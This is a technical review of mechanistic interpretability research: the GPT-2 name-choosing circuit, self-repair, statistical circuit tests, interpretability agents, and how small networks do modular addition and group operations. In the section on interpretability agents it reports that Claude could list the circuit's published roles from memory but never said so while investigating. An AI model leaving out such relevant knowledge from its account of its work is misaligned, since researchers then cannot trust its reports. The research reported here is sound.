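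### Seven classes of heads

A simple algorithm solves the task. It finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads carry out this algorithm.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". They then inserted one head's activation from the second run into the first, but only along the direct route from that head to the output. If the logit difference fell, the head's direct contribution mattered. Next, they looked for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had found.

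| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
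| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that information to signal the repetition |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" to the output if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles is uneven, but it is strong for the name movers. The team calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

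The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about where the first "John" stands and one about which name it is. The team separated them by inserting these heads' activations from altered sentences. The results roughly fit the equation

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other person, and the name variable is 0 if the signal concerns an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

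Wang and colleagues were less sure about the duplicate token and induction heads, and skipped some checks on them for lack of time. The induction heads behave like induction heads on repeated random text, but in this circuit they supply a pointer to an earlier position instead of predicting the next token. The team did not work out how they do this.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

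To test the circuit, the team ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next but remove the information about which name appeared twice. The team left all the MLPs in place, so the circuit is really 26 heads plus all the MLPs. The MLPs matter, since the average logit difference fell to −1.1 when the team ablated all of them except the first.

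Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and K a set of heads, and let C∖K mean the circuit without those heads. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads in it for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

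Faithfulness isn't enough, because a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. A model might have two identical routes to the answer, either of which is sufficient. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but if a researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works.

The example also explains why minimality involves a set K. In a circuit with both routes, removing one head from the first changes nothing, because the second still works. The head's contribution becomes visible only after the researcher removes the second route.

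### A simpler circuit that was faithful and incomplete

For comparison, the team also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads: the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous token heads, plus two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Judged on faithfulness alone, this circuit was better than the 26-head one. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46, hence its score of 87%.

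Removing heads exposed the simpler circuit's weakness. Without the three name movers, the full model lost only 5% of its logit difference, but the simpler circuit has no other heads that copy names to the output. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that had taken over in the full model and added the eight strongest as backup name movers, a cutoff they admit was arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers in normal operation, and one ordinarily favours the wrong name.

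The larger circuit also includes the two negative heads and three duplicate token and induction heads whose attention is less clear-cut. Without the negative heads, the circuit reaches a logit difference of 4.07, so it does the task better than the full model. Including them lowers the difference to about 3.1, but they belong in the circuit because the model uses them. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

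The additions fixed only part of the problem. When the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes, they judged the remaining gaps between the larger circuit and the model to be small. But the figures in their appendix imply that without the name movers, the circuit keeps a logit difference of 2.11, while the model keeps about 3.4. They then searched for sets whose removal would widen the gap, building each set by repeatedly adding the most influential head from a random sample. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Gaps were similarly large for the simpler circuit. The sets found by this search mixed heads from several classes, which made it hard to tell what was missing from the circuit.

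All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but some barely passed. The two weakest backup heads each changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the model's total logit difference, and only after the team had removed a favourable set of other heads.

The explanation predicted a new kind of mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the right name too should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the share to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the rise. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also found that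 the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't explain.

### Self-repair

The backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for the loss of an earlier one. The negative heads also compensated. With the name movers gone, they opposed the right name less, and one began to support it. Self-repair can reverse the apparent effect of a head. After the team removed two name movers from the circuit, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

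Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the phenomenon on ordinary text. They compared the loss they expected from ablating a head with the loss they observed:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit of the right token, excluding any effect it has through later parts of the model. If a head adds 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

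They found self-repair in many later heads, in models from several families with up to 7 billion weights. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot. Ablating the same head could worsen the prediction by almost the head's full direct effect on one token and improve the prediction on another.

LayerNorm may account for 30% of the effect. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. Suppose a token has a logit of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor multiplies the rest by 1.02. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier heads wrote and compensate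 when a head's output is missing.

The LayerNorm effect doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected was the cause of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even when they replaced a head's activations with those from other inputs (resampling), so Redwood Research's argument that this method avoids setting off backups needs qualifying. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it mattered most, the LayerNorm divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Ablating a single head therefore often understates how much the intact model relies on it, whichever replacement the researcher uses.

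### What the 87% depends on

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections between heads at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections at those positions matches their hypothesis best, and when Miller and colleagues did this, they found the median mentioned earlier, which was well above 100%.

Less obvious choices also affected the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. The score rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. It was also higher when the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than when it comes second.

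The order of averaging and dividing also changed the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores for their circuit. With the second method, a sentence on which the model barely prefers one name can produce a very large percentage, because the divisor is close to zero.

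Miller and colleagues do not conclude that one procedure is right. Under zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include the parts that detect that a name should come next. If Wang and colleagues had measured differently, they might have included different connections and arrived at a different algorithm.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

It is also unclear what to compare the 87% score with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned criteria similar to Wang and colleagues' into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits.

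The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The circuit passes unless the data show that its chance of outperforming the model is more than 10 percentage points away from one half. A circuit that does slightly worse than the model on every input therefore fails badly, no matter how close their average scores are.

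The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the rest of the model still varies with the full model's performance. If it does, the circuit leaves out something relevant to the task.

To test whether the circuit is minimal, they remove one connection at a time and measure the effect. For comparison, they add random, presumably useless paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing a connection from those. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than most of the removals from the random paths.

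| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

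The compiled programs, whose circuits are known in advance, pass every test from Shi and colleagues, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The induction result doesn't conflict with the poor causal scrubbing scores, because Shi and colleagues' tests check which connections matter, not what they compute. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test did not detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss one.

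The name circuit did much better when compared with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of its own size. The removal comparison is less reliable, because removing the name circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when activations were swapped in from altered sentences. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues warn that such scores are sensitive to peculiarities of the test data.

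They then pruned the circuits, starting with the connections that had mattered least. The circuit for choosing a later year kept its faithfulness after losing about half of its connections, and the name circuit after losing about 20%. As they removed more from the name circuit, its faithfulness rose and fell instead of steadily declining. They link this to the negative heads.

This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head is needed. They tested heads rather than connections, and first removed other heads that could hide a contribution. Shi and colleagues removed connections from an otherwise intact circuit, where a connection to a backup head can look useless. Their pruning result concerns only faithfulness, and a smaller circuit can be faithful yet lack the model's backup heads, as was already clear from the 13-head circuit.

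### One task, several circuits

These tests don't distinguish between versions of the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked whether a model handles every version of a task in the same way. They wrote variants of the name task that each changed one aspect, such as using three people instead of two, passive instead of active sentences, or single letters instead of names. They did the same for three other tasks.

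For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit automatically. The method estimates how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, averages the estimates and keeps the top 5% of connections. They then tested the circuit on 200 new prompts of the same variant and 200 of another. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it is no better than ablating everything. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance could explain.

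| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name, GPT-2 small | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Right name, two larger models | 14 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In GPT-2 small, no two variants of the name task had circuits that each worked on the other's prompts. A circuit can score much lower on another variant's prompts than on its own. In the box task, a model is given a list of objects and boxes and has to output what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the circuit for the first object on the list scored 0.93 on prompts about that object and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

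If transfer fails in only one direction, that may only mean that one mechanism includes the other. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are better evidence of different mechanisms, and four of them come from the name task.

A high faithfulness score would not have revealed this. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box problems and searched for a single circuit in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The separate circuits for the two tasks scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks but only 0.12 and −0.17 on each other's. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but it was mostly a combination of the separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

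They propose to group prompts on which similar connections matter, and only then average the estimates and find one circuit for each group. On a mixture of name sentences and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the procedure produced seven groups without using task labels, and no group contained both kinds of prompt. The four groups of name sentences partly matched the sentence variants, with one made up of three-person sentences and another of two-person sentences.

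Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the procedure largely kept the variants apart. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, and a fifth pair showed a fainter separation. Randomly chosen groups showed such a separation in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the procedure did not consistently outperform random grouping. The researchers also helped the procedure by specifying the number of variants. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses that still need testing.

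They tested only circuits from an automated search, not Wang and colleagues' 26 heads. Still, the results are a reason to narrow the original claim to two-person sentences built from 15 similar templates. They might also help explain why Miller and colleagues found different scores for the two orders of names, although nobody has shown that the model uses a different mechanism for each.

### Agents that propose and test roles for heads

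Wang and colleagues worked out the heads' roles by hand. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. The agent received a list of the heads in a known circuit and 20 example prompts, and studied one head at a time. In each round it reviewed its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could see where a head attended, check which tokens an activation favoured, and swap in activations from prompts it wrote itself. In one case, it replaced the gift in a prompt with a conversation to test whether the head responded only to giving. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 experiments per head. Claude then grouped the heads by role.

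The researchers tested the agent on six published circuits, including the name circuit without its backup heads. They used a second language model, GPT-5, to match each of the agent's descriptions to a published role. The agent's descriptions matched the human accounts fairly often but not consistently. Overall, the agent did no better than Claude did in a single request, with a fixed set of results and no further experiments.

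Some disagreements came from errors in the human accounts. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in a Pythia model a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Some agreements were also suspect because Claude could list the heads of the name circuit and their roles when asked directly, without any experiments. It had evidently learned the published result in training, but it never mentioned this during its investigation. To test whether it was using the evidence at all, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore not simply reciting the answer, but its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could reflect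 either memory or an ability to interpret noisy results.

They also proposed a check that doesn't require a human explanation of the circuit. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. They used this to score how well a grouping puts interchangeable heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the name circuit, Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups scored −0.28. The human classes are much better than chance, but the heads within them are far from perfectly interchangeable.

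In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) left out the name task because of the risk of memorisation. They used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the true role of each of their 163 components was known. Their agent proposes a hypothesis about a component, writes down which result would refute it, and runs code to intervene on the component. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent keeps it on record and proposes another.

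| Model running the agent | Right category of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The five categories are coarse, and an agent that always chose the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and none of the models did well on them.

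In another trial, on an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. As before, the agents' answers could be compared only with a published human account.

The stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed. They failed more often in testing, where their plans left out necessary checks, their code crashed, or they finished without confirming or refuting the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans of the four, but nearly half of its attempts to run code ended in an error.

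## How small networks add modulo a number

A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all, whereas they can test the name circuit in GPT-2 small on only a sample of the possible sentences about two people. They also fully understand the mathematics of modular addition. Even so, they have proposed several accounts of how such networks add, and have had to revise most of them.

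In modular addition, the count starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12, with 12 o'clock counting as 0. Seven hours after 8 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because 8 + 7 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, on 30% of the possible input pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

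### Adding angles

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. With modulus n, the number a gets the angle a × k × 360°/n, where k is a whole number called the frequency. If n = 12, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart when k = 1, as on a clock face, and 150° apart when k = 5.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it cannot simply add two angles. It has to use the identities

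cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 8 + 7 on the clock, with k = 1, the procedure goes like this:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, places 8 at 240° and 7 at 210°. Their cosines and sines are (−0.5, −0.866) and (−0.866, −0.5).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these. The cosine of the sum is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. This is the point at 90°.
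3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(90° − 30° × c). The right answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

The right answer, 3, only narrowly beats its neighbours, 2 and 4. With k = 5, it again scores 1, but they each score −0.87. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 3 a total of 2 and no other number more than 1. With a modulus of 113 and a single frequency, the top two scores would differ by only about 0.0015, so using several frequencies helps a great deal.

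The team found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five cosine terms, one for each of these frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. The MLP's activations also contained the sines and cosines of the summed angles, and the predicted formulas accounted for 93–98% of the variance in the relevant directions.

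Ablations supported the account. Removing any key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, whereas removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When the team removed the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 (ln 113) that results from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

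The 70% improvement shows that the network contains something that slightly hurts it and that the account leaves out. This hardly matters in practice, because the loss was only 0.00000024 to begin with. A more important gap is that the account does not explain how the MLP's neurons together produce the sine and cosine of a sum. Each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The team could describe 433 of the 512 neurons well with formulas that each use waves of a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but the formulas only describe the neurons individually.

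The account also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed at each stage of training using only the key frequencies. This restricted performance began to improve well before accuracy on new pairs did. The angle-adding circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised.

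### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks add in another way. They named the procedure above the Clock and compared two transformers that add modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention and used the Clock. In the second, they fixed the attention to weight all positions equally on every input. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the second could not use attention to multiply.

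The network's procedure is called the Pizza because it works with points inside the circle. The network averages the points for the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 7 add up to 3, and their midpoint is (−0.683, −0.683), at 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is at 45°, on the same line through the centre. Doubling 45° gives 90°, the angle of 3, and doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same angle.

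To double an angle, the network can use the approximation

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

The calculation requires only absolute values, which two ReLUs can compute, one handling positive inputs and the other negative inputs. For the midpoint of 8 and 7, the cosine part is 0.683 − 0.683 = 0, and a similar formula gives 0.966 for the sine part. The network gets (0, 0.966), close to the Clock's (0, 1).

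The two procedures predict different logits. With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score of a candidate c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This distance is zero for 0 and 6, which are opposite each other, and also for 3 and 9, although 0 + 6 = 6 and 3 + 9 = 0 modulo 12. A Pizza with one circle therefore cannot distinguish these sums and needs other circles to do so.

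This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to distinguish the networks. When they kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at the differences between a and b where the Pizza should fail. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the Clock network. They also measured how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference, as a share of its overall variation. This share was 0.17 in the Pizza network and 0.85 in the Clock network. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two numbers' vectors. The two responses should be the same in a Pizza network, and their similarity was 0.99, compared with 0.33 in the Clock network.

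For single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula explained 75%, and someone who knew only that formula might have taken this as partial confirmation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes the same problem using artificial data. Clock-type waves explained 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza outputs, and Pizza-type waves explained the same share in artificial Clock outputs. Measuring how much the second account adds to the first is more informative. Adding Pizza waves to the Clock waves raised the explained share by 19 percentage points for the artificial Pizza. For the trained networks in that study, it raised the share by at most 0.12 points, about as much as for random noise, so those networks looked like Clocks.

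Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between fixed and ordinary. Networks closer to fixed attention learned the Pizza and those closer to ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a sharp change between the two. In wider networks, this change happened closer to ordinary attention. Near the boundary, some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

The Clock was one of several procedures the networks used, and adding the Pizza still left most of the trained networks unexplained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met the team's strict standard for a circle, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the team left analyzing them to later work.

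### One description for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general algorithm. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one solve a problem modulo 12 by solving it modulo 3 and modulo 4. For example, 8 + 7 = 15 leaves no remainder when divided by 3, so the answer modulo 12 must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11. Only 3 is in both sets, which mathematicians call cosets.

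Early results suggested that networks do something similar when the modulus has suitable factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that corresponds to exact cosets. They also learned frequencies that don't, and the neurons for both kinds looked alike. The theorem also can't split a prime modulus such as 59 or 113.

McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the hypothesis. They define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for some frequency k. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 are close together. With k = 5, the numbers are arranged in a different order, and 10, 3 and 8 are next to each other. If the answer belongs to both sets, it must be 3. Real neurons respond by degrees and to a larger part of the circle, but the principle is the same. Each neuron activates only on an approximate coset or, in later layers,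 on a combination of them, and the output is highest where the evidence from different frequencies agrees.

This should work with few frequencies even for a large modulus. If a network has m randomly chosen frequencies, they prove that the right answer outscores every other by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and a margin of a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1), the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. For a modulus of one million, twelve are enough.

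They tested this by training networks on moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves, and accuracy usually stayed at 100% across many training settings and in networks with up to four layers. In transformers with several layers, simple waves in a and b weren't enough after the first layer, so they added terms for a + b. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

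These results support the general description, but the Clock and the Pizza are still different procedures. The new account covers both because it is less specific about how a network's weights do the computation, and the measures from Zhong and colleagues still distinguish the two. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar unification in geometric terms. A pair of angles is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and their sum is a point on a circle. Under the paper's hypothesis, Clock and Pizza networks compute the same map from the torus to the circle through different intermediate steps.

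McCracken and colleagues could not explain why a plain one-layer MLP learns about n/2 frequencies but only a handful when it has a trainable embedding or another layer. They also did not determine how many neurons each frequency needs. Nine months later, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still described earlier work as lacking a conclusive account of the whole learning process.

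The Fourier approach has also been useful for multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying these numbers amounts to adding exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, and both 8 and 3⁶ equal 1 modulo 7. Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead analyses such a transformer with waves suited to multiplication.

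### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn other group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five cards form a group in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The result is also one of the 120, and it can depend on the order.

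*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the Clock to all groups. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, these matrices can be rotations. The network supposedly looks up the matrices for the inputs x and y and multiplies them. For every candidate z, it then adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix for "x, then y, then z undone". If z is the right answer, the last step cancels the first two and the sum is as large as possible. For a rotation in the plane by an angle θ, the sum is 2 cos θ, twice the Clock's score.

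Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it uses cosets. In their account, a neuron corresponds to a coset, such as the set of all rearrangements that move card 2 to position 4. The neuron's two inputs cancel out if the combined rearrangement is in this set. Otherwise the neuron can activate, and it then raises the scores of rearrangements outside the set. With enough of these neurons, only the right answer should keep a high score.

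In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both accounts described real properties of the neurons. In all the networks they examined, each neuron's weights came from a single basic type of matrix representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and were nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Neither account explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how ReLUs multiply matrices. The coset account allowed many possible weights, including some that would make the network perform badly, and left out the bias added to the output.

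Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by intervening on the network, and the results were consistent with it. But Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the account could not be true and got results in the same direction, so the interventions were weak evidence for the account.

The missing structure was a small set of vectors that each matrix rearranges within the set. For rearrangements of five cards, the simplest such set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix reorders the vectors just as the corresponding rearrangement reorders the cards. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. For any inputs x and y, the neurons' outputs add up to a score that depends only on how a candidate differs from the right answer.

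For any one neuron's input weights, the new description is logically equivalent to the two old ones combined. It mainly adds how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights, and how different neurons relate to each other. It also explains why networks in the earlier work learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, although both have matrices of the same size. The more common one needs a set of 5 vectors and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

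McCracken and colleagues treat the coset results as refuting the matrix account. Given the properties that Wu and colleagues found together in every network, it seems more accurate to call both accounts incomplete. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) likewise credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two.

### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues evaluated the accounts by turning each one into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which judges an explanation by how close the proven value is to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof requires. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any explanation, but takes the most computation. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation,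 but is useless. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a high value with little computation.

Gross and colleagues developed the method on a simpler task than addition. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4.

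To get a valid proof, the researchers have to assume that whatever the explanation doesn't cover takes the values that hurt performance most, which they describe as an ablation. The table shows four of their 102 proof strategies, with averages over the 151 networks.

| What the proof uses | Proven accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input tested | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
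| The network's division into three separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also the head's preference for larger numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also a simplified version of the attention weights | 67.5% | 4 million |

The division into paths reduces the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The proof needs so much less computation because it has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. If the network is right on all the relevant ones, it must also be right on the others.

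Proofs based on more detailed explanations took less computation but proved lower accuracy, partly because the explanations don't match the network exactly. For the same type of proof, the proven accuracy tended to be higher when the attention weights were closer to the simplified version, although in the clearest case this closeness explained only 41% of the variation between networks. The proof technique also matters, as the third strategy in the table proved only 34.9% accuracy without a trick for bounding sums more tightly.

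For the card rearrangements, Wu and colleagues used the explanation to build an idealised network from the real one's weights. They then calculated the right answer's lead over the others in the idealised network, and how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. Suppose the right answer leads by 5. If the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must still get the answer right. If the differences could reduce it by 6, the researchers have to count the input as wrong in their proof. The guarantee therefore holds even if the explanation is false, though the bound will be poor.

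Because the idealised network treats all inputs alike, one run is enough to check the correct answer's lead over the others. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing all 14,400 pairs. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks but nothing for roughly half, and the average guarantee was 50.4%. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

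The failures showed where the new explanation was wrong. In some of the networks without a useful guarantee, the neurons lacked a shared direction described in the explanation. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, perhaps because training had settled on a worse solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Of the networks, 45 had at least one of these defects. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

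A low guarantee is weaker evidence than a high one, since the researchers may have been more pessimistic than necessary when turning an explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues say this about their treatment of the coset account. Its guarantee of 0% doesn't mean the account was worthless, especially since half of their own explanation came from it.

### How the MLP does its part

The demand for short proofs also exposed the gap in the Fourier account of addition, which doesn't explain how the MLP produces the sine and cosine of a sum. Without that explanation, researchers can verify that it does so only by running the MLP on every pair of numbers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip and colleagues argue that analysing a component without shortening its description doesn't really reduce what is unknown about it. They aimed to bound the MLP's behaviour in a number of steps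 proportional to its number of weights. For a network the size of the one Nanda and colleagues used, this would take on the order of 66,000 steps, compared with more than 800 million for running all 12,769 pairs.

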